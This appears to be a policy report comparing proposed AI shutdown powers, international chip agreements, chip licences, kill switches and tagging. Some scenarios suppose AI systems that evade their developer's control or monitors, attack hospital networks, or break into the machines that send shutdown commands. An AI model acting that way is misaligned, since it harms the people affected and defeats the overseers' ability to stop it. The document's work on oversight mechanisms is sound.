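The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs says this emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

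The SAFE draft also comes closer to a compute cap than the other bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to specify limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and to stay within them. Compute is one of the main inputs, so the centre could presumably use this clause to limit training runs without Congress setting a figure for compute.

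Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would give the government less power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's test for blocking a model is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

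The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment before defending the decision. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the department would bear the burden of justifying its order at a fast administrative hearing, and the developer could then go to court. Trahan has since revised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before any advanced model's release.

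| Proposal | Who can stop a model | Grounds | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model has no approval | The developer, before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | The model has to pass the government's tests before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred | The department decides, and the company can object afterwards |
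| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The department, at a hearing after the order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | The department, before the order |

If the government has to win in court before it can block a model, a dangerous one can keep running while the judges consider the evidence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of Anthropic's draft, also notes that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it running. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible, and the company has said it will revise another part of the draft, on state laws.

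If the government can act first, a mistaken or malicious order can shut down a lawful service that hospitals and businesses use. Hashim suggests that Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". That is an inference about motives, but the June export controls show why a developer might worry.

If a model is already attacking computers, waiting for a court seems a worse error than acting without one. There is usually time for a judge to rule on a model that might become dangerous after release. For attacks under way, a law could allow an immediate order that lapsed after a few days unless a court extended it.

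### An international agency and a chips agreement

National laws cannot stop a developer in another country. Belfield's international design, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, would divide the work among four institutions.

Oversight would start with national regulators. Developers would notify them of planned frontier training runs and later submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

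An International AI Agency would then check whether each country's system met a common standard. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also share the benefits of the technology, which would give countries without large AI companies a reason to join. The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the standard by barring the export of advanced chips to countries that the agency had not certified. Belfield's plan for this agreement starts with unique identifiers and a chip registry, then adds random audits, and only after that adds features built into the chips.

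The fourth institution would train frontier models itself. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and its allies. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than rival projects run by large technology companies or single states.

The plan's main strength is that it relies on withholding chips, which countries want, and this requires no police or soldiers abroad. The concentrated supply chain also helps. Belfield notes that only one to three companies perform many of the steps in making AI chips, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

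But the exporting states would have most of the real power. The agency might judge that a country had broken the rules, yet only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others could withhold the chips and equipment. Refusing to export would do little to a country that already had enough chips or could make its own. The United States would be a regulated country, the most important exporter and the leader of the largest AI project, so other countries would reasonably doubt that it would apply the rules to itself.

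Signs of this distrust appeared even before anyone proposed to cap a country's compute. President Biden's 2023 order mostly required reports, but a French government commission on AI, quoted by Bernabei and colleagues, said that it helped to reinforce American dominance "by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities".

Negotiations could also take too long. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech that began serious talks. The atomic agency's statute then took three years to negotiate and another year to come into force. If an AI agreement started in December 2026 and took the same 11 years, it would be ready in late 2037. Both of Ansari's dates for when control over the chip supply might fade would have passed by then. Belfield accepts that the full design may take years or decades,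 and so proposes building it in steps that are useful on their own.

### Weekly signatures for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a much simpler arrangement in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. He wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. The essay presents this "soft pause" as a fallback in case liability rules prove too weak.

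Under Buterin's proposal, each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it keep running only if three major international bodies each provided a signature every week. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt, which is partly why Buterin aims for less than a complete stop.

The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the three bodies would have to permit all the chips or none of them, unlike an authority that licenses chips one by one. Buterin suggests that chips could also require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so that nobody could receive them in secret.

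This would prevent one of the worst abuses, because the keyholders could not switch off a rival's chips and leave their own running. It would also make judging violations much simpler, because the keyholders would only have to decide whether the whole world should pause, rather than rule on individual companies.

For the same reason, the design could not enforce an ordinary cap. If one company started a prohibited training run, the three bodies could stop it only by stopping nearly everyone's AI chips, including those that hospitals or weather services relied on, which they would almost certainly be reluctant to do. The switch would therefore suit only a global emergency that all three bodies recognised, or that at least one was willing to act on alone.

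### Does shared control restrain power or create it?

Under Buterin's rule, a single keyholder's refusal would stop the chips. This can restrain a reckless government or company that wants to race ahead, since it could not continue without the others' consent. It can also reassure rivals, because a government may be willing to pause if it knows that its competitor cannot quietly resume.

A keyholder could also threaten to withhold its signature to win trade concessions, a change in the rules or a seat on another committee, even if it did not believe that AI was dangerous. Suppose all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world had the lock and rented for an average of $2.50 an hour. A week without the signature would idle about $8.5 billion of computing, not counting the losses of businesses that depended on it.

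A shutdown of everyone's chips would hurt some countries much more than others. If the United States and China both held keys and China refused to let the chips run, about seven times as much American compute as Chinese compute would sit idle. An international agency with no chips would lose nothing directly, so it might be a more neutral keyholder, but it would also have less reason to avoid a needless shutdown.

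Requiring only two of three signatures would remove each keyholder's veto, but two keyholders could then outvote the third. A great power would probably not let its economy depend on a switch on those terms. It is therefore hard to address Sastry and colleagues' warning about the power of veto-holders by changing the voting rule alone. It may be more practical to limit what a veto can do, for example by letting chips continue at reduced speed or by requiring a keyholder to confirm its refusal every week.

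Power would also be concentrated without a switch, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and their executives can already decide who uses it. The case for shared control is strongest if AI is about to give a few companies or governments power that nobody else could check. If that danger is smaller, a switch could concentrate power more than AI would without one.

### The nuclear precedent

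Supporters of multiparty control often cite *permissive action links*, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons. A crew cannot arm a locked weapon without a code from higher command. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. The United States worried that an officer, an ally or a thief might use one of these weapons without permission.

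The locks show that a government can put a dangerous technology under reliable technical control without making it useless. But the comparison with AI chips fails in several ways:

| | Nuclear weapons | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state | Locked, and almost never used | Running day and night |
| Cost of a false lock | Usually none in peacetime | Idle data centres and lost services |
| Who has physical control | Armed forces that want the lock to work | Owners who may want to break it |
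| Number | Thousands | More than 20 million |
| What the code approves | The use of one weapon | Computing that could be harmless or dangerous |

Permissive action links also leave authority at the top with one person. An American president can order the use of a nuclear weapon without anyone else's agreement, though launching it may take two or more people. The links help the president control subordinates, while multiparty control of AI chips is supposed to restrain the most powerful decision-makers.

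A closer precedent is the "dual key" system for the American Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1958 to 1963. A British and an American officer each had a key, and a launch needed both, so either government could veto it. But the system involved only two close allies and 60 missiles, and withholding the keys didn't stop either country's economy.

### Capture and abuse

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is high in frontier AI because, as Belfield notes, the rules would apply to only about five to ten companies. Officials would keep meeting the same few lobbyists and would need to hire experts from the same few employers.

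AI companies could also gain influence through the evaluators they pay. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay the evaluators who assess them, as long as payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator would still want the company's business the following year. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. A regulator could reduce the problem by licensing evaluators and assigning them to companies at random.

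Companies might also welcome a cap that protected their lead. If governments capped training runs at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations tomorrow, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, but no competitor could legally train a model with as much compute. A cap below the training compute of the largest existing model therefore needs a rule for models that already exceed it.

Government abuse is harder to prevent, since the government also writes the rules. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss, would decide whether an incident had occurred and how to respond. Each year, the same official could redefine which companies and systems the law covered, after considering several listed factors and any others that seemed relevant. An administration could use this flexibility to keep up with technology, or to target a company it disliked and spare one it favoured.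 Reports to Congress and court review would make such abuse harder, but a shutdown could still happen in the meantime.

Giving only one agency the power to stop AI models protects developers from contradictory orders and improvised uses of other laws, such as the export controls of June 2026, but leaves no alternative if that agency is captured or slow. Anthropic's draft would effectively give this power to the Commerce Department alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would likewise be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on the same grounds.

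### Legal limits

American law has not settled how far a government can make a technology company work against its own customers' security. In 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to help it break into an iPhone that had belonged to an attacker in San Bernardino, California, and Apple fought the demand in court. Bernabei and colleagues recount that the FBI then paid someone else to open the phone, so no court decided the main question.

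A chip switch might raise a similar dispute if the government ordered Nvidia to add a licence check to chips it had already sold. The government would have a stronger case than the FBI, which relied on a general statute from 1789, if Congress had passed a law specifically requiring the check. Owners could still argue that disabling their chips took their property without compensation, especially if they had broken no rule.

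Bernabei and colleagues also ask who would do the verifying, what information the verifiers would collect and how they would protect it. They propose limiting chip monitoring to facts that a regulator needs, such as whether training has passed a compute threshold, and excluding the training data. But their list of acceptable information includes snapshots of a model's weights, which are most leading companies' most valuable secret. A chip that reported only a count of operations would be much less intrusive.

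### Approving what nobody may see

Keyholders who approve individual training runs need information about them. If a keyholder sees only a hash of the program, its signature confirms which program will run, but not whether it is safe. If the keyholder sees the code and data, it learns secrets that it could steal or leak to a competitor. With five keyholders from rival countries, a developer would have to trust all five with those secrets.

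Simple facts are easier to check without revealing private information. Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. This could help enforce a cap, because the auditor only has to detect hidden computing, not understand it. Deciding whether a particular run is dangerous takes far more information. A safety case for a run would include the developer's security arrangements and evidence about the capabilities it expects.

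The public may see even less, because the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt the non-public information that companies submit from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. There are good reasons for this, since a report on how a model evaded its monitors could help someone repeat the attack. But the exemption could also make it hard for voters and competitors to tell whether a shutdown was justified. The department would have to tell Congress what it had determined, what it had ordered and which company was involved, but the bill does not require it to publish any of this.

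Military AI would be the hardest case. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that sell access to their systems, so it would not cover a model that a government built for its own use. Under an international agreement, a government could refuse to describe a military training run to the other keyholders. If they signed anyway, a government could pass off any dangerous project as a military one. But letting them refuse would give them a veto over that country's defence programme, which no major military power seems likely to accept.

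## Why do chipmakers and governments object to kill switches?

Dividing the keys among several governments would not satisfy critics who object to any chip that an outsider can stop. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argued against such switches in March 2024, soon after RAND and CNAS published their licensing proposals. Castro warned in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that the switches would impose costs on American chipmakers, make their products less competitive, and leave users at home and abroad worried that Washington could shut down their computers.

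Castro was criticising theoretical ideas. But by August 2025, a congressman had proposed a kill switch, the Chinese government had summoned Nvidia over one, and Nvidia had publicly rejected all such switches.

### From Foster's plan to "No Kill Switches"

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, announced a plan on 5 May 2025 to regulate exported chips. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster wanted the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking these chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Reuters noted that preventing them from starting up would be technically harder than tracking them.

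In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published later that month, Foster (2025) explained how the licence would work. Whenever the chip started, it would check a trusted timer, which Nvidia's modules already contain, and refuse to run if its licence had expired. A licence might last six months. Foster gave the example of a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia had inspected and approved, then found empty a week or two later. An expiring licence would eventually make the missing chips useless, but a smuggler who took them just after a renewal could use them for almost six months, or longer if the chips checked only at start-up and nobody restarted them.

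Foster also wanted licences to do more than stop smuggling. Owners of large clusters might have to report what they were doing before they could renew their licences. Governments would have to negotiate the conditions for a licence, which Foster hoped would make AI safety conferences "mean something". Since other democracies would not let President Trump alone decide whose chips could run, Foster suggested giving keys to six countries and letting any four issue a licence, which meant any three could block one.

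The switch soon dropped out of the legislation. Foster and three colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling*, 2025). According to Foster, the bill required location checks but only a study of expiring licences. It also has a clause stating that it should not be read as requiring a kill switch.

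On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced chip designed for the Chinese market. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) gave Foster's bill as context.

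This was weak evidence against the H20. A company can know how to build a shutdown function without putting one in a particular chip, and the statement Xinhua reported mentions no test that found one. But the summons showed that an American proposal could damage trust in American chips before it became law.

The next day, Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors for remote access or control, according to Qian's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (2025). Nvidia gave a longer answer on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber was answering both people who suspected that the switches already existed and American policymakers who wanted to require them.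 He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to take this position, because the Trump administration had reversed its restrictions on H20 sales to China only weeks earlier. But the security argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

### Would a switch make chips less secure?

Reber argues that good security uses several layers so that no single failure can shut down a system, and that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Reber also calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers" and lists equipment that contains Nvidia processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

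The danger is narrower than that list suggests, because the main proposals cover data-centre AI chips, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices. A hospital's scanner would not contain the switch, but the hospital could still suffer if it relied on a data centre whose chips stopped working.

Supporters can also reply that today's chips already depend on a central key, which Nvidia uses to sign firmware. But a thief who stole that key would still have to get harmful firmware onto the chips, whereas an attacker could stop licensed chips just by blocking their renewals.

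Reber is right about this added risk, but whether a switch is worth having also depends on how much harm it could prevent, which Reber does not address in the statement. The benefit may well be too small for ordinary export enforcement, but it could be much larger if governments needed to stop a catastrophic training run.

### A secret backdoor and a published licence check

Nvidia's statement treats backdoors and kill switches as much the same thing, but they differ in what buyers know and what outsiders can do:

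| Feature | What the buyer knows | Who controls it | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret backdoor | Nothing | Whoever planted or discovered it | Anything from spying to shutdown |
| Clipper chip | That it exists, but not how its secret algorithm works | The US government | Read encrypted messages |
| Published licence check | That it exists, how it works and who holds the keys | The licensing authority | Stop or slow the chip by refusing a licence |
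| Optional monitoring software | What the software reports | The user, who can choose not to install it | See the chip's condition or rough location |

The Clipper chip was an American encryption device from 1993 with built-in government access. Reber cites it as a warning because researchers found serious flaws in it and the government access undermined users' confidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the comparison doesn't apply to location checks. It says the checks could run on software the chip's owner controls, and would not expose the owner's data or affect the chip's work. The Fund also points out that Clipper's algorithms were secret.

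Only part of this reply applies to a licence check. A simple licence check need not read the owner's data either, and its designers could publish every detail. But its purpose is to affect the chip's work, and the owner could not be free to remove it. The Fund itself opposes kill switches.

Researchers who favour chip licences therefore rely on disclosure, outside audits and narrow powers. The FlexHEG proposals, for example, include open-source devices and a baseline of computations that never need a licence. Castro's critique also leaves some room for narrower controls. Castro calls RAND's "fixed set", which limits links between chips, much less controversial than offline licensing.

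Disclosure and audits can help reassure a buyer who fears an undisclosed function. The buyer could study the published design and have a laboratory take apart a sample of chips. This is expensive, and a buyer without its own laboratory would have to trust someone else's. The published licence check could also make people more suspicious that the chip had other, undisclosed functions.

An audit cannot reassure a buyer who understands the licence check but distrusts the people who hold the keys. If the documented design lets a foreign government refuse to renew a licence, an honest inspection will confirm that. The buyer then needs limits on that government's power, such as independent keyholders, a right of appeal or a chip that slows down instead of stopping. Foster's plan to divide the keys among six countries addresses this problem better than publishing the design would, though a country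 outside the six might see little difference between one foreign keyholder and several.

### Foreign control over a country's computers

Castro gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 chips from Nvidia and then sells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could make the chips useless by refusing further licences. An American official would see this as enforcement, but an Indian official might notice that the same refusal could disable the chips of a company that had done nothing wrong, perhaps during a trade dispute.

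Castro notes that the United States has itself objected to this kind of foreign control. The Biden administration warned that China might remotely access or disable cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. If the United States considers that unacceptable, it can hardly expect other governments to welcome an American kill switch in their data centres.

Foreign control of a product can matter to a friendly buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or retreated from buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concerns about US control through its software. But those governments also cited rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy, and the case does not show that foreign control would decide a purchase of AI chips.

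Supporters of a switch can reply that these countries already depend on American decisions. Washington can refuse to export new chips, and its June 2026 order against foreign users led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. But a country can keep using chips it has already bought after a dispute with Washington, and a switch would take away that independence. A government that had just lost access to an American model might therefore be even less willing to accept one.

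The best answer to the sovereignty objection may be that a buyer might reasonably prefer a chip with a switch to no chip at all, if Washington would otherwise refuse the sale. Foster thinks expiring licences will be necessary when companies deploy advanced chips in countries with "intermediate levels of trust", such as Malaysia. Buyers would have much less reason to accept a switch if they could get the same chip without one, or if Washington might add new conditions after delivery.

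### Would buyers choose other chips?

Critics expect kill switches to reduce American companies' sales and speed up the development of rivals. Castro argues that locks would add no value for customers and would further weaken American companies that export controls already hurt. CSIS thinks that embedded controls in general, including location checks, could create openings for chipmakers in Europe and Israel and would help Beijing argue for technological independence.

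Nvidia could lose a lot of business if this is right. In his written testimony to the Senate in December 2026, Jensen Huang put AI infrastructure "built on American technology" first among his principles. China alone brought Nvidia $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its sales, according to Reuters. That was the business at stake before the H20 dispute, not the amount Nvidia lost because of it.

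The closest thing to evidence of lost sales comes from China. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national-security work. The authorities had sent their notices over the previous few weeks, so some may have come before the summons.

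It is hard to tell how much the backdoor allegation mattered. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the H20 was not Nvidia's best product, so the authorities might have discouraged its use anyway and found the allegation convenient. If suspicion did reduce sales, it did so without a confirmed switch, which suggests that Nvidia could lose some Chinese business whether or not it built one, though it could no longer deny having a switch if it did.

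CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, writing that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives and that American technology companies lost business, but it does not quantify the losses. The comparison may also be weak because a buyer could replace an encryption device more easily than a data centre full of AI chips and the software written for them. Customers' reaction to Intel On Demand is some evidence that they dislike locked features, but they objected to paying extra, not to foreign control.

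The prediction seems more plausible over ten years than over two. Huawei ships only about 3% of AI chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that China cannot yet meet global demand, so most buyers who want many powerful chips soon have few alternatives. Over a longer period, governments could pay for domestic chips even if they were worse, as China already does, and a foreign-controlled switch would make that spending easier to justify.

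The Fund argues that location checks could increase exports to honest buyers rather than reduce them, because if Washington cannot track chips, it may block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common. A switch could in principle have the same benefit. But Washington might approve a sale with only a location check, in which case adding a switch would increase distrust without bringing in more customers.

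China's own distrust also matters less if Washington bans sales of the best chips there anyway. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress plans to attach a measure to the defence bill that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia would then have no legal sales of those chips in China to lose because of a switch, and the lost sales that matter would be in places such as India, the Gulf and South-East Asia, where buyers can still choose.

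### How much would a switch cost?

Castro predicts "considerable costs" for chipmakers but gives no estimate. CSIS estimates that location checks would require a firmware update costing under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest annual figure is about 0.01% of the sales implied by Reuters' numbers for Nvidia. CSIS says companies would also have to pay for audits, legal work and incident response plans.

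A switch would cost more than chip tagging because a missed message could stop the customer's work, so the authority would need secure keys, staff on call at all hours and a reliable way to deliver licences. The hardware cost depends on the design. A check in existing firmware might add almost nothing to the price of a chip, but without special circuits, FlexHEG's encryption could take about 3% of an H100's capacity. That is worth about $750 on a $25,000 chip, or $750 million across a million chips.

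Mistakes could also be expensive. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, wrongly shutting down a data centre with 10,000 of them for a day would waste $600,000 of computing, not counting its customers' losses. Someone would have to decide in advance whether the authority, the chipmaker or the data centre pays. Buyers might accept a switch more readily if the authority had to compensate them for its errors.

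### Reactions in 2026

Beijing has objected to American chip controls even when they include no kill switch. According to reports in July 2026, senators planned to add three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, who accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Since Beijing opposes the whole policy, removing the kill switch from the bill was unlikely to win its approval. The removal may matter more to buyers in other countries, whose main worry could be losing chips they have already paid for.

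Nvidia has moved much closer to accepting tracking. The location tool it developed in 2025 was at first software that customers could choose to install, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that by late November 2026, cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips had to use the tool to prove where their chips were. It is too early to know whether this requirement will drive customers away.

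In 2025, Reber defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" as quite different from hardware backdoors. The new requirement also weakens that distinction, because the location tool is no longer optional for these cloud companies. The tool still only reports on the chip, however, and Huang's Senate testimony did not mention any function that would disable one. Nvidia seems willing to make some customers reveal where their chips are, but has given no public sign that it would let anyone switch them off.

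American lawmakers have also become more open to shutdown powers, but mainly for AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act would have developers stop their models and leave the chips running. According to CSIS, the study of stronger mechanisms in the 2025 Chip Security Act could cover slowing chips down, though the bill's clause on kill switches would make such a requirement hard to defend.

A government may be able to shut down chips in its own country without building a lock into them. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that an operator can disconnect anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. They recommend identifying the least disruptive action that would end an incident and the organisation able to carry it out. For a data centre in Virginia, that could mean phoning the operator. A smuggler running a data centre in China is unlikely to cooperate, which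 is why Foster wanted the chips themselves to check for a licence.

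## How do caps and switches compare with tagging?

Most owners of AI chips will respond to an American regulator, but smugglers in China won't, so the tool a government needs depends partly on who has the chips. The table compares tagging (a registry combined with location checks) with caps and switches. It separates caps that officials and courts enforce from caps that the chip enforces itself.

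| | Tagging | Cap enforced by law | Cap enforced on the chip | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority learns | Who owns each chip and roughly where it is | What developers report and auditors can confirm | How much computing the chips have done, if they report it | Which chips request licences, and what owners must disclose to get them |
| What it can prevent | Nothing directly, though it may deter smugglers | Large runs by developers who fear penalties | Large runs, even by owners who ignore the law | All computing on the chip |
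| Speed of response | Days to detect, often months or years to punish | Immediate if the regulator refuses permission in advance, slow afterwards | Immediate at the limit | Seconds for a kill command, up to a full licence period for expiry |
| Readiness | Near-term | Ready, but based on self-reported figures | Needs R&D; built-in link limits are speculative | Simple firmware version possible within months; secure versions need R&D |
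| Coverage of installed chips | Potentially all in a registry, fewer in location checks | All within the law's reach | Almost none | Only those that accept new firmware |
| Cost to lawful users | Reports and audits | High for a few developers, low for others | Possible slowdowns and counting errors | Outages if licences arrive late |
| Harm if abused | Exposure of business secrets | Favouritism between companies | Unfair limits that are hard to appeal | Shutdown of essential services |
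| Trust required between states | Some, to share records or admit inspectors | A lot, since each must believe the other's reports | A lot, mainly in the hardware | The most, since others can stop a state's chips |

The tools that could prevent the most are generally the furthest from ready and the most dangerous if misused. The legal cap is a partial exception because it can stop a very large training run without new hardware. However, it works only on developers within reach of the courts.

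The simpler tools also cover more of today's chips. Manufacturers already number their advanced chips, so a government could begin a registry with paperwork. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

Location checks cover far fewer chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, February 2026) noted that Nvidia's location software appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which are newer than the H100.

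Almost no chips have on-chip caps yet. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That would greatly increase coverage, but the processor is still a design.

### A shipment diverted to a barred buyer

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 5,000 H100s, registers them at its own data centre, and secretly sends them to a barred buyer in China.

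Tagging doesn't stop the sale, because the company's papers are in order, but it detects the smuggling at the first location check after the chips leave, when they reply too slowly or not at all. Without location checks, the authority has to rely on inspectors, whom smugglers may fool more than once. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the conspirators reused their dummy servers to deceive a Commerce Department audit.

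Punishment can take much longer than detection. American investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its sales records on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026)). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, 18 months after that request. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department suspected them of diverting chips to China. Location checks might have produced evidence sooner, but any diverted chips could have kept running throughout the investigation.

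A legal cap doesn't help at any step. The barred buyer will not report its training runs to the US government, and a cap on each country's chips would count the 5,000 chips against Malaysia instead of China. An on-chip cap would still apply after the chips arrived, but it would only reduce their value. For example, a limit on links between chips would keep the buyer from using all 5,000 efficiently to train one model.

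An expiring licence is the only one of these tools that could make the chips useless to the buyer. The regulator would have to learn of the diversion before the next renewal, probably through a location check. Even then, 30-day licences would let the buyer perform up to about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, five times the MIRI treaty's limit for a training run. A kill command would probably fail because the buyer could keep the chips offline.

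### A known company planning a run above the limit

Suppose the law prohibits training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An American company with 100,000 H100s plans a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which would take about 87 days.

The legal cap can stop this run before it starts, because the company has to register its plan and the regulator can refuse permission. A large company with customers and shareholders is unlikely to defy the refusal openly. The cap fails if the company lies about the size of the run and nobody checks. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

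Cloud records could help with such checks. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, from signs such as power use and network traffic. But those tests were done in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer who disguises the work.

Tagging helps at the planning stage by showing that a company has enough chips for a training run, but it does not show whether the company will use them to train a model or serve customers. If the company rents its chips, the registry may list only the cloud provider.

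An on-chip cap would halt the run on day 29, when the count reached 10<sup>26</sup>, whatever the company had told the regulator. The cap would require hardware that could track the run across every chip, and the company could avoid the cap by using older chips without counters.

A switch could be used only after someone had discovered the run, and withholding licences would also stop the company's other work on the same chips. A court order would be a better first choice. The switch would be useful only if the company ignored the order and officials could not get into the data centre.

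### A running system that must stop within hours

In the third case, an AI system is attacking hospital networks, and officials want to stop it within six hours.

Investigators first have to find the chips running the program behind the attack. If they can trace the attack to a data centre, they can look up in a registry who owns the chips there and whom to call. If they can't, tagging fails because it does not record which programs a chip is running.

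A legal or on-chip cap on training fails because the model already exists, and its developer may have obeyed every limit. A cap on a cluster's operations per second would restrict how many copies of the model could run there, but it would not stop the model from running.

A kill command could work within seconds if the chips were online and the keyholders agreed quickly. Expiring licences would be much too slow. If expiry times were spread evenly, fewer than 1% of the chips would stop within six hours with 30-day licences, and a quarter would stop with one-day licences.

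*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects to full-chip kill switches partly because they would also stop harmless work on the same chips. It favours a control that can slow a chip by varying amounts and that the AI model running on the chip cannot reach. Keeping the control out of the model's reach would matter if the model had broken into the computers that send the shutdown commands.

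The fastest solution may be for the data centre's operator to disconnect the machines or for the developer to shut down its own system, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to do. A kill command would matter most if neither cooperated, but it would work only if the chips had the switch and stayed online.

### What each tool needs from the others

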